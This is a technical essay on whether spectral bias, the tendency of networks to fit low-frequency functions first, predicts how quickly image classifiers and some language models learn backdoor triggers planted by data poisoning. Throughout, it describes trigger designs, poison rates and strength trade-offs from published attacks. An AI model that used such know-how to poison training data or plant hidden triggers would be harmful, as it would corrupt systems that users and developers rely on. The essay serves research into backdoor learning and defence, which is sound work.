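# Spectral bias and the frequency principle as predictors of how easily backdoor triggers are learned

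## Backdoor triggers, learnability and two meanings of frequency

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a neural network give an attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input, and behave normally otherwise. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means tampering with some of the training examples. Networks learn some triggers within one or two epochs (passes through the training data) and others slowly or hardly at all. One possible explanation is spectral bias, also called the frequency principle, which is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a target function before the rapidly varying ones. If that tendency carries over to backdoors, a trigger's frequency should predict how easily a network learns it. This literature uses "frequency" in two senses,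 and spectral bias concerns only one of them.

Suppose an attacker can edit the data that someone will use to train an image classifier. The data is CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker picks 2,500 photographs (5% of the set), stamps a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The victim then trains the classifier as usual. Every training image with the square is labelled "airplane", so the network learns to associate the square with that label just by minimising its training loss. The trained network classifies unmodified photographs about as well as it would have without the attack, but it labels a photograph of a frog with the square as an airplane.

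*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), defines the standard ratios for describing such a case. The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, here 5%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy, which the survey calls "benign accuracy", is the network's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. An attack works if the attack success rate is high and clean accuracy barely changes.

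Patch triggers, like the white square, overwrite a small region of the image. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced them and found that a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten-digit image made the network output the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images, while the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Blended triggers cover the whole image. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed a pattern $k$ into an image $x$ as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where the blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. They used two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise.

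Smooth triggers are patterns whose energy lies in low image frequencies, so they look like faint, gradual shading. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) built them by repeatedly passing a candidate pattern through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail.

### What "easy to learn" can mean

Learnability could mean how much training time, how high a poison rate or how strong a trigger is needed to reach a given attack success rate. Trigger strength is the size of the change to the input, normally measured by its Euclidean norm. A trigger that is easy to learn by one of these measures is often, but not always, easy to learn by the others.

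Training time is the least often used measure of learnability. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured it by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracking the training loss on triggered and clean examples separately. For all nine, the loss fell much faster on triggered examples than on clean ones. For six, it was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were two that work on a network's internal features and SIG, which adds a sinusoidal wave across the whole image. Yet the final attack success rate was above 99% for eight of the nine, including SIG (99.46%). Most attack papers report only this final rate, which makes the corner patch and the sine wave look about equally learnable.

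Later work on other kinds of model shows larger gaps in training time. In experiments on diffusion models, which generate images, the trigger in *TooBad* (2026) reached nearly 100% success within 3 to 5 epochs at poison rates of 5% and 10%. The two methods compared with it still failed completely at epoch 5 and needed more than 30 to 50 epochs to approach that rate. Whether those two triggers count as learnable therefore depends on when training stops. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) formalizes training time as the minimum number of consecutive malicious training steps needed to implant the backdoor fully.

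Backdoor attacks can succeed at very low poison rates. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, four of six attacks came close to 100% success at a rate of 0.5%. Comparing rates between papers requires some care because researchers calculate them differently. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the training set and kept the originals, so their "10%" is about 9% of the enlarged set.

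The 2017 experiments of Chen and colleagues are still useful evidence on trigger strength. They trained a face recognition network from scratch on about 600,000 images, 115 of them poisoned, and tested the triggers at a blend ratio of 0.2. A Hello Kitty trigger blended into the poisoned training images at a ratio of 0.02 succeeded 83% of the time, while random noise succeeded 54% of the time with a training ratio ten times higher. The blend ratio is only a rough measure of strength, because the change to the image is $\alpha(k-x)$ and its norm depends on the pattern as well as on $\alpha$. They also took a network that other researchers had trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer. There, Hello Kitty reached 93% success with 1,154 poisoned images, while noise reached nearly 100% with 11. Noise had the advantage of higher blend ratios in this second comparison, but a reversal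 this large suggests that learnability depends on both the trigger and the network.

How easily a model learns a trigger also depends on what else in the data predicts the attacker's label. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, the success rate of a patch trigger climbs within the first few epochs at a poison rate of about 1%. When the poisoned examples also carry a text trigger, the model learns the text trigger after one epoch, and the success rate of the patch alone stays near zero.

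A stronger trigger can reach the same attack success rate with a lower poison rate. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, describe this trade-off with a "budget curve", which gives the smallest trigger strength $\alpha$ that reaches a given attack success rate at poison fraction $\pi$. Here $\alpha$ is the length of the shift that the trigger adds to the input, and $\pi$ is measured as a share of one of two classes. They solve for the curve exactly in a small model.

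If the model is linear, poisoning shifts its weights toward the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. Adding the trigger to a test input moves it by $\alpha$ in the same direction, which shifts the model's output toward the attacker's class by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. Keeping that shift constant as $\pi$ shrinks requires $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$. If the model can learn its own features, it learns one that responds to the square of the trigger's size, with a weight that is itself proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The shift is then proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, so $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$ is enough. If an attacker cuts the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100, the trigger therefore has to be ten times as strong for the linear model, but only about three times as strong for the feature-learning model.

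Seddik and Seddik solve for the weights that minimise the loss, so their derivation describes the end of training and does not include training time. Spectral bias, by contrast, concerns how fast a network learns. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) states the frequency principle this way: a network learns the component of frequency $q$ at a rate that falls as $q$ rises. In the simplest models, the error in that component shrinks like $e^{-r_q t}$, with a smaller $r_q$ for a higher frequency. The network eventually fits every component with a positive rate. Taken strictly, then, spectral bias predicts the order in which a network learns components, but not the result of unlimited training.

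Training runs end, so slow learning can look like a failure to learn. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) gives a clear example in language models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own outputs. At low poison rates, the attack success rate was often low after a fixed number of epochs. When training was extended to 16 epochs, a student of the same size as its teacher reached 27% at a poison rate of 1%, with most of the rise in the last two epochs. Students of a different size from their teacher stayed near zero throughout, so short training doesn't explain every low success rate. Still, a low final success rate is weak evidence about frequency unless someone has also checked how the rate changed during training.

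### Image frequency

Image frequency describes how rapidly pixel values change from place to place within a picture. The usual tool for measuring it in backdoor research is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns. For an image with brightness $g_{x,y}$ at pixel $(x,y)$, the coefficients are

$$D_{k_1,k_2} = w(k_1)\,w(k_2)\sum_{x=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N_2-1} g_{x,y}\,\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N_1}\left(x+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k_1\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N_2}\left(y+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k_2\right]$$

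where the $w$ terms only fix the scale. Each coefficient measures how much of one pattern the image contains. Index $(0,0)$ is a flat field, the average brightness. Index $(1,0)$ is a single fade from light to dark across the picture. Low indices in general describe gradual change, and high ones describe fine texture: in an image 32 pixels wide, the cosine with index 31 changes sign at every pixel. Photographs of natural scenes have most of their energy at low indices. As Zeng and colleagues note, their average spectrum falls off roughly with the square of the frequency.

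The transform is linear, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's. A small square with sharp edges is made up of many cosines, including high-index ones. In a checkerboard of one-pixel squares on a 32 by 32 grid, about two thirds of the energy is in the highest-index coefficient, $(31,31)$.

### Function frequency

Function frequency describes how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. It is easiest to see with one input and one output, because the network's function can be plotted as a curve. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, use the target $y = \sin(x) + \sin(2x)$. Early in training, the network's curve looks like $\sin(x)$ alone, and the faster oscillation, $\sin(2x)$, appears later. This example involves no images, so it has no image frequency.

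An image classifier is also a function, but with more inputs. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and the classifier assigns an output to every point. The classifier's frequency along coordinate $i$ measures how fast the output changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter or darker. Image frequency instead measures how fast brightness changes from pixel to pixel across a single fixed picture. If the function frequency is high, a small change to the picture can change the classifier's answer.

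Xu and colleagues say explicitly that their principle concerns the frequency of the function, not of the image. Five years later, *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) still describes misconceptions about these two kinds of frequency as widespread among researchers.

The checkerboard shows how far apart the two can be. Let $c$ be the pattern, with $+1$ on the white squares and $-1$ on the black ones, and let the attacker add a faint copy, $\varepsilon c$, to each poisoned image. Now take any image $x$, add up its brightness on the white squares, subtract its brightness on the black squares, and divide by the norm of $c$:

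$$s(x) = \frac{c \cdot x}{\lVert c \rVert}$$

In an ordinary photograph neighbouring pixels nearly agree, so the sum nearly cancels and $s$ is close to zero. Adding $\varepsilon c$ raises $s$ by $\varepsilon\lVert c\rVert$, whatever the photograph shows. The rule "checkerboard present, answer A" therefore needs only a score for A that is low when $s$ is near zero and high when $s$ is near $\varepsilon\lVert c\rVert$. Plotted against $s$, that is a curve that goes up once and stays up, which is about as simple as a curve can be while still doing something. The pattern sits at the top of the image-frequency scale and the rule near the bottom of the function-frequency scale. (How near depends on $\varepsilon$, since a fainter trigger leaves less room for the climb and makes it steeper.)

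*Anti-Backdoor Learning* lists a black-and-white checkerboard among the simple triggers and attributes it to BadNets, one of the attacks whose training loss was almost zero after two epochs. Parity is a rule of the opposite kind. It outputs A when an even number of certain pixels are bright, so its output reverses every time one of those pixels switches. Xu and colleagues give it as an example of a function whose spectrum concentrates at high frequencies.

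### The question in two forms

Smoothness alone is a poor guide to how easily a network learns a trigger. When Zeng and colleagues made smooth triggers simply by filtering random patches and photographs, training took more epochs than with their optimised smooth trigger, and the attack success rate averaged only about 76%. The naive hypothesis that networks learn smooth triggers first has some appeal because networks trained on photographs often learn the low image frequencies first. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning* attributes this to the data, in which low image frequencies dominate the statistical structure. Such a regularity in the data is different from spectral bias.

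Stated carefully, the claim is that networks first learn the triggers that require low-frequency functions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for something close to this in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. In their account, the mapping from triggered inputs to the attacker's label converges faster than the mapping for the ordinary task because it has a lower frequency. They worked with text, which has no pixels, so "frequency" can only refer to the function. However, they only compared a backdoor with the clean task. Whether function frequency also predicts which of two triggers is learned faster is a harder question, and a fair test would have to hold poison rate and trigger strength fixed and count training steps.

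## Why neural networks fit low-frequency functions first

The first evidence for spectral bias came from curves, where a function's frequency is easy to compute. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks on a sum of ten sine waves,

$$g(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i)$$

with frequencies $k_i = 5, 10, \dots, 50$ and random phases $\varphi_i$. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The training data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. During training, Rahaman and colleagues repeatedly took the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided its amplitude at each frequency by the target's amplitude there. This ratio reaches 1 when the network has fitted the wave, and it got there first for the slow waves. In a second experiment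 the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that fitting the fast waves first would have cut the loss more. The network still fitted the slow ones first.

Xu and colleagues independently found the same order with a different kind of network. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 tanh units, whose activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve, to fit $\sin(x)+\sin(3x)+\sin(5x)$. They tracked the relative error at each frequency, $|\hat h_k-\hat f_k|/|\hat f_k|$, where $\hat h_k$ and $\hat f_k$ are the Fourier coefficients of the network's output and of the target. The error fell very quickly at the lowest frequency, much more slowly at the second, and last at the third.

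The Jacobi method, a standard iterative scheme for solving equations numerically, removes high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues ran it and a neural network on the same equation and found that the two reduced errors in opposite orders. The low-frequency preference therefore depends at least partly on neural networks and how people train them, rather than on gradual fitting alone.

Images are harder to analyse because a full Fourier transform over thousands of pixel coordinates is impractical. Xu and colleagues used two substitutes. The first measures frequency only along the direction in input space in which the training images vary most. The second takes a weighted average of the labels of nearby images as the low-frequency part of each image's label, and the remainder as the high-frequency part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared each part with the corresponding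 part of the labels. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, including with the large convolutional network VGG16, the low-frequency error fell much faster than the high-frequency error.

### The neural tangent kernel account

The standard explanation rests on a simple question: if training corrects the network's output on one example, how much does the output on another example change? Let $f(x)$ be the output for input $x$, let $w$ be the network's weights, and let $r_j=f(x_j)-y_j$ be the current error on training example $j$. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights in proportion to $-\eta\sum_j r_j\,\partial f(x_j)/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. That change in the weights alters the output on every example $i$, so the errors evolve as

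$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=-\eta\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,r_j,\qquad K(x_i,x_j)=\left\langle\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial w},\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial w}\right\rangle$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights matter for both examples.

In general $K$ changes as the weights change. In a very wide network, however, each weight moves so little that $K$ stays close to its initial value. The equation is then a linear system with a constant matrix, and its eigenvectors decouple it. An eigenvector here is a pattern of errors over the training set that $K$ merely rescales, by a factor $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue. If $a_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ in the current error, then $da_i/dt=-\eta\lambda_i a_i$, which gives

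$$a_i(t)=a_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

Each pattern shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. The fraction that remains does not depend on the starting size $a_i(0)$, which fits Rahaman and colleagues' finding that larger amplitudes did not move high-frequency waves earlier in the learning order.

It remains to show that slowly varying patterns have the large eigenvalues. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked this out for inputs spread evenly around a circle. For a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), the kernel depends only on the angle $\theta$ between two inputs:

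$$K(\theta)=\frac{(1+\cos\theta)(\pi-\theta)}{4\pi}$$

This is largest at $\theta=0$ and falls to zero on the opposite side of the circle, so a correction at one point spreads to its neighbours and fades with distance. If the error varies slowly, neighbouring points need corrections in the same direction, and these add up. If it varies rapidly, neighbouring corrections have opposite signs and mostly cancel. Because the kernel depends only on the angle, its eigenvectors are exactly the sines and cosines, and for $k\ge 2$ the eigenvalues are

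$$\lambda_k=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\pi^2k^2} & k \text{ odd}\\[2ex] \dfrac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2} & k \text{ even}\end{cases}$$

Both fall roughly as $1/k^2$.

Suppose for simplicity that $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ exactly. The error at frequency $k$ is then proportional to $e^{-\eta t/k^2}$, and it falls to 5% of its starting value at $t\approx 3k^2/\eta$. This takes $3/\eta$ for the component at $k=1$ and $300/\eta$ for the component at $k=10$, 100 times as long. When the error at $k=1$ has fallen to 5% of its starting value, the error at $k=10$ is still at 97%.

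With the exact eigenvalues, the ratio between $k=1$ and $k=10$ is larger, about 217, because $k=1$ has an unusually large eigenvalue of $1/\pi^2+1/8$. The ratio between $k=3$ and $k=30$ is almost exactly 100. The constant component, $k=0$, has a slightly smaller eigenvalue than $k=1$, so even in this idealized case the eigenvalues do not always decrease with frequency.

To test the square law, Basri and colleagues trained separate networks on single frequencies and counted the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. Theory predicts that training time grows as $k^p$ with $p=2$. They measured an exponent of 1.94 for a two-layer network, 1.94 for one with five hidden layers and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. With cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, the exponent was 2.34. These networks were far from infinitely wide (the deep ones had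 256 units per layer), so the kernel account's prediction roughly held even where its assumption of infinite width did not.

A two-layer ReLU network without bias terms cannot represent odd frequencies of 3 or higher, so it can learn $\cos(4\theta)$ but never properly learns $\cos(3\theta)$. Learning speed therefore depends on the eigenvalue, and frequency predicts that speed well only when eigenvalues decrease as frequency increases.

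Training time grows faster with frequency when inputs have more dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, where each input has three coordinates, theory predicts that the time needed to learn a function of frequency $k$ grows as about $k^3$, and Basri and colleagues measured exponents between 2.74 and 3.13. In general, the predicted exponent is the number of coordinates. The prediction is a limit for very high frequencies and assumes evenly spread data, so it gives no usable number for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 pixel values. Photographs also fill only a thin, curved part of pixel space. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a surface with a complicated shape, because a function can change quickly along a winding surface while changing slowly through the space around it.

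Spectral bias also affects which function a network learns when several fit the training data. In one of Basri and colleagues' examples, a deep network filled a gap between training points with a slow wave, although a more direct curve would also have fitted. Xu and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which a rapidly varying function has too few training examples. The sample then contains spurious low-frequency patterns, and the network fits those first. It can then match every training example and still be wrong almost everywhere else.

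### Rare examples and sparse regions

So far the inputs have been evenly spread. Real data are clumped, and in a poisoned training set the triggered examples are rare by design. This should matter because every training example contributes one term to the sum in the first kernel equation, so an error in a sparse region gets fewer corrections from neighbouring examples than an error in a crowded one.

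Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, made this precise for data on a circle whose density is constant within each of several regions. They proved that a wide two-layer network learns a sine wave of frequency $\kappa$ in a number of steps that grows as

$$\frac{\kappa^2}{p^*}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $p^*$ is the lowest density anywhere on the circle. When they trained a network on three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the speeds of learning came out at 1:1.96:3.89. For higher dimensions they have a conjecture and simulations, which agree less well. On a sphere with one half four times as dense as the other, the denser half converged about three times as fast. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) later proved that frequency bias occurs with non-uniform data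 by a different method.

Dense data can therefore offset the delay caused by high frequency. In one demonstration by Basri and colleagues, the network took 40 epochs to fit a slow wave in a sparse region, and by then it had already fitted most of a fast wave in a dense region. According to the formula, a hundredfold drop in density increases fitting time as much as a tenfold rise in frequency.

If triggered images formed a region of their own, a backdoor with a poison rate of 1% would face about that disadvantage, and halving the poison rate would double the time needed to learn it. But in Li, Koren and colleagues' experiments, networks fitted the triggered examples faster than the clean ones, so something must more than offset the rarity of triggered examples.

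Basri and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits after randomly changing half of the labels. Accuracy on clean test images rose sharply and then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. The network therefore learned the wrong labels last, so wrong labels do not explain why backdoors are learned quickly. Poisoned examples also carry wrong labels, but they share a trigger, so a single rule covers all of them. The theorem also refers to density in input space, where a faint trigger barely moves an image, so it is doubtful that poisoned images form a separate sparse region. How simple the shared rule is depends on the trigger, and the kernel account alone does not determine it.

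### Function frequency in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers

Circles and sine waves are much simpler than the functions modern image classifiers learn. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs made the most direct measurements of spectral bias in such classifiers in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), using two methods because neither was sufficient alone.

The first method, which extends an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, hides a wave in the training labels. For each CIFAR-10 image $x$ they moved some of the label's probability from the correct class to all ten classes equally, by an amount

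$$S(x)=\alpha\left(1+\sin\left(2\pi f\,(\lVert x\rVert-\overline{\lVert x\rVert})\right)\right)$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the Euclidean norm of the image, the bar marks its average over the data, and $f$ is the function frequency under test. At $f=0.04$, the labels go from more certain to less certain and back each time the norm grows by 25. When a classifier was trained from scratch on these labels, its predictions on unseen images began to follow waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but never followed the highest frequencies within 250 epochs. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily, so width reduces the bias without removing it.

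This method requires changing the labels and retraining for every frequency, but the second works on any trained classifier. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took pairs of validation images, blended one into the other in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the predicted class probabilities at each step. They then used a Fourier transform along each path to measure the share of the variation above a fixed frequency. They analyzed same-class and different-class pairs separately.

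On CIFAR-10, frequency rose along between-class paths during training, as spectral bias would suggest, but fell along within-class paths. A trained classifier is thus nearly flat inside each class and changes abruptly between classes, so no single number describes its frequency. The gap between the two kinds of path was wider in more accurate models, whether the accuracy came from a better architecture, longer training, more data, better data augmentation or self-distillation (training a second copy of the network on the first one's predictions).

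On ImageNet, between-class frequencies also rose during training, but within-class frequencies fell for some architectures, such as ResNets, and rose slowly for others. One likely reason for the mixed results is that ImageNet classes are more varied. In a standard ResNet-50, the classes with the highest within-class frequencies tended to be those whose images differed most from one another.

Image frequency affects learning even when function frequency is held constant. In another experiment, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fixed the function frequency of the label wave and varied its direction in pixel space, where each direction is a striped pattern of a particular image frequency. The CIFAR-10 network learned the wave most readily along patterns of low but non-zero image frequency. The researchers offer three possible causes without choosing between them: photographs supply denser data along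 those directions, photographs contain little high-frequency energy, or convolutional networks have a built-in preference for those directions.

### How general the principle is

The kernel account assumes that $K$ stays fixed during training, but networks of practical size change their internal features as they train, which changes $K$. Basri and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that kernel models do somewhat worse than ordinary networks and that researchers still disagreed about how much the kernel explains.

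Other arguments for spectral bias do not assume a fixed kernel. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and Rahaman and colleagues showed that the Fourier amplitudes of such a function must decay with frequency $k$ at least as fast as $1/k^2$, and much faster in most directions. How much high-frequency content the function can have depends on how steep its pieces are, which depends on the size of the weights, and the weights grow only gradually during training. Xu and colleagues proved that low frequencies dominate the gradient in tanh networks with small initial weights. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extended this argument to deeper networks and to the early, middle and final stages of training.

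The broadest theorem so far is from 2026. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, split the squared error $L$ into a part $L_{\le q}$ at frequencies up to a cutoff $q$ and a remainder. They proved that

$$\left|1-\frac{dL_{\le q}/dt}{dL/dt}\right|\le\beta\,q^{-m}$$

as long as training has not stalled, where $m$ reflects how smooth the error is as a function of the input and $\beta$ is a constant. If the right-hand side is small, nearly all of the current improvement comes from frequencies below $q$. The result needs only fairly mild smoothness conditions and a learning rate small enough to treat training as continuous, and Lu and colleagues apply it to convolutional networks and transformers as well as simpler ones. It is weaker than it may look, though. When $\beta q^{-m}$ is 1 or more the bound is no use, and $\beta$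 depends on the network and the data. The theorem guarantees that sufficiently high frequencies contribute little. It does not rank two given frequencies, which is what a comparison between two triggers would need.

In *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, Wang and Gu (2026) examine whether lower frequencies converge faster in models that are weighted sums of fixed functions. They find that this is not always true, and they give conditions under which it is. The question is difficult partly because sine waves are usually not eigenvectors of the training process, so errors at different frequencies affect one another.

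The direct damping of the error at a given frequency is the product of the model's capacity (how much of that frequency it can represent) and its speed (how fast it learns the part it can represent). If a network hasn't learned a trigger after a few epochs, low capacity or low speed could be responsible, but longer training only helps with low speed.

The activation function, which is the response curve of each unit, also affects the learning rates. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines spectral bias through eigenvalues, as the kernel account does. In its analysis of a shallow model with $N$ ReLU features, the ratio of the fastest learning rate to the slowest grows as $N^4$, and some other activation functions give a smaller spread. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, report that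 tanh and a smoothed version of ReLU produced smoother fits than ReLU in a physics application. These two results are hard to combine because the first concerns learning rates and the second concerns the function at the end of training. Depth also affects the rates. In the kernel calculations of Basri and colleagues, deep networks learned frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5, but shallow networks did not.

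Changing the architecture can remove most of the bias, at least in one dimension. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* multiplies each ReLU feature by a window, so that the feature acts only on a short stretch of the input. In ordinary regression, this cut the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of learning from 190,000 to 4.5 at the same model size, and the benefit persisted when the hidden layer was also trained. With a loss that depends on the function's slope, as in some methods for solving physical equations, the same windows caused high frequencies to be learned first. Correcting this required adding a preconditioner to the optimizer, which rescales the gradient so that slow components catch up. The low-frequency preference therefore depends on the whole training set-up, including the loss and the optimizer.

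Feature learning remains the largest gap in the theory, and it could matter a lot for backdoors. In Seddik and Seddik's small model, a network that learned its own features needed a much weaker trigger at low poison rates than a linear one did. If a real network's features start responding to the trigger during training, the eigenvalue for the backdoor rises, and a learning speed calculated from the initial kernel would be too low.

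## What kind of function a trigger requires

The checkerboard example extends to any fixed pattern that an attacker adds to every poisoned image. Write the trigger as $\alpha v$, where $v$ is the pattern scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ is the trigger strength. A detector again needs only the score $s=v\cdot x$, so it has the form

$$f(x)=g(v\cdot x)$$

where $g$ is a curve with a single input, and the trigger raises that input by exactly $\alpha$.

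How fast $g$ must change depends only on $\alpha$. Suppose $g$ stays between $-1$ and $1$ and contains no frequency above $k$ cycles per unit of distance. It then needs at least half a cycle, a distance of $1/(2k)$, to climb from $-1$ to $1$. The climb has to fit into a distance of $\alpha$, so

$$k\ge\frac{1}{2\alpha}$$

Halving the trigger's strength doubles the frequencies a detector needs. The bound applies to detectors of any form, because every detector's output must rise by the same amount along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\alpha v$.

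This gives only the highest frequencies that a detector needs. A curve that rises once and stays up has most of its energy at lower frequencies, and a network that has fitted only those already gives triggered images somewhat higher scores. The waves that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added to the CIFAR-10 labels are harder to learn in this respect, because all of their variation is at one frequency and there is no lower-frequency part to fit first.

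The image frequency of $v$ does not appear in the bound. For a function of many inputs, a frequency is a vector. Its direction is the pattern along which the output oscillates, and its length is how fast the output oscillates. *Ridges, Neural Networks, and the Radon Transform* (2022) derives the Fourier transform of functions of the form $g(v\cdot x)$. The transform equals the spectrum of $g$ along the line through the origin in direction $v$, and is zero everywhere else. Function frequency is the length of the vector, while image frequency is a property of its direction, so replacing a smooth pattern with a jagged one rotates the line without changing any lengths.

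There is some evidence that real detectors have this step-like shape. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, varied trigger strength separately in training and testing on CIFAR-10. For blended and sinusoidal triggers, once the training trigger was strong enough for the network to learn it, stronger test triggers activated the backdoor more reliably than weaker ones, as they would with a rising step. But the form $g(v\cdot x)$ is only approximate for convolutional networks. In the same tests, a network trained on a patch in one top corner often responded to the patch in the other top corner, although the two patches have no pixels in common.

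A network also has to find the direction $v$ among thousands of possible ones. Kernel models are bad at this because their features are fixed. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) uses functions of a single direction as one of the simplest cases where kernel models do worse than gradient-based methods that learn features. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the quadratic feature that detects the trigger has zero weight without poisoned data. With poisoned data, its weight depends on how well the feature's direction overlaps with the trigger. When they trained the direction as well, the overlap reached between 0.6 and 0.95 of its maximum. So the bound on $k$ describes the function that a network has to learn, but a rate calculated from a fixed kernel may greatly overstate how long the network takes to learn it.

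### A brightness shift and a checkerboard

Take a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1. One trigger adds $8/255$ to every pixel, which makes the whole image slightly brighter. Another adds $8/255$ on the white squares of a one-pixel checkerboard and subtracts it on the black ones. Both change all 1,024 pixels by the same amount, so they have the same strength:

$$\alpha=\sqrt{1024}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.0$$

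The two triggers are at opposite ends of the image-frequency scale, but each needs a detector with frequencies up to at least 0.5 cycles per unit of distance. Halving the change to each pixel raises this minimum to 1.0 for both.

On real photographs, a network would probably learn a checkerboard trigger more easily than a small uniform brightness shift. Average brightness varies a lot between photographs and can hide the shift, whereas the checkerboard score of a clean photograph is always close to zero. This difference comes from the data, since the network's output must rise equally steeply for both triggers.

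The same estimate shows that trigger strength alone explains little about whether a network learns the backdoor before its ordinary task. In colour, a change of $8/255$ per pixel has a norm of about 1.7, while two random CIFAR-10 photographs are roughly 20 apart. With a faint trigger, the network must therefore change its answer over a much shorter distance than the one between typical photographs. On this measure alone, the network should learn the backdoor late, but in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* it learned the backdoor early. This is probably because the backdoor only requires the network's output to rise once along a single direction shared by every image, while the ordinary task requires many different boundaries.

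### Why image frequency alone should not matter

Under certain conditions, a symmetry argument proves that a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, learns two triggers of equal strength equally fast. The bound on $k$ doesn't prove this.

With the usual scaling, the DCT is an orthogonal change of basis, so it preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a result for fully connected networks trained by gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights. If the same orthogonal matrix $R$ transforms every training and test image, the distribution of the network's predictions over random initializations does not change.

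The proof compares one network trained on images $x$ with another trained on $Rx$. The first layer of the first network computes $W_1x$. If the second network starts with weights $W_1R^\top$, its first layer computes $W_1R^\top Rx=W_1x$, so its later layers receive the same inputs as in the first network. Under Gaussian initialization, $W_1R^\top$ and $W_1$ are equally likely starting weights.

The two networks' outputs agree after every training step, and so do their learning curves. Each example contributes a term $\delta x^\top$ to the gradient of the first layer's weights, where $\delta$ is the error signal that reaches that layer. On the rotated data this term becomes $\delta x^\top R^\top$, the same update in the rotated basis. The result holds for any depth and width, and Li and colleagues extend it to random mini-batches, momentum and a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

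They used this symmetry to show that fully connected networks can need far more training examples than convolutional ones, but it also applies to triggers. Suppose the pixels are independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, and the ordinary task depends only on directions perpendicular to both the brightness shift and the checkerboard. Some rotation then turns one trigger into the other and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent must therefore learn both backdoors at the same speed on average. It has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so it can't respond to image frequency as such.

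If image frequency does affect learning speed, at least one condition of the argument must fail. The data may vary more along some image frequencies than others, as photographs do. The architecture may treat neighbouring pixels specially, as convolution does. Or the optimizer may depend on the choice of coordinates. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network preferred patterns of low image frequency, and the explanations they offered all concerned the data or the architecture. The optimizer could also explain this preference.

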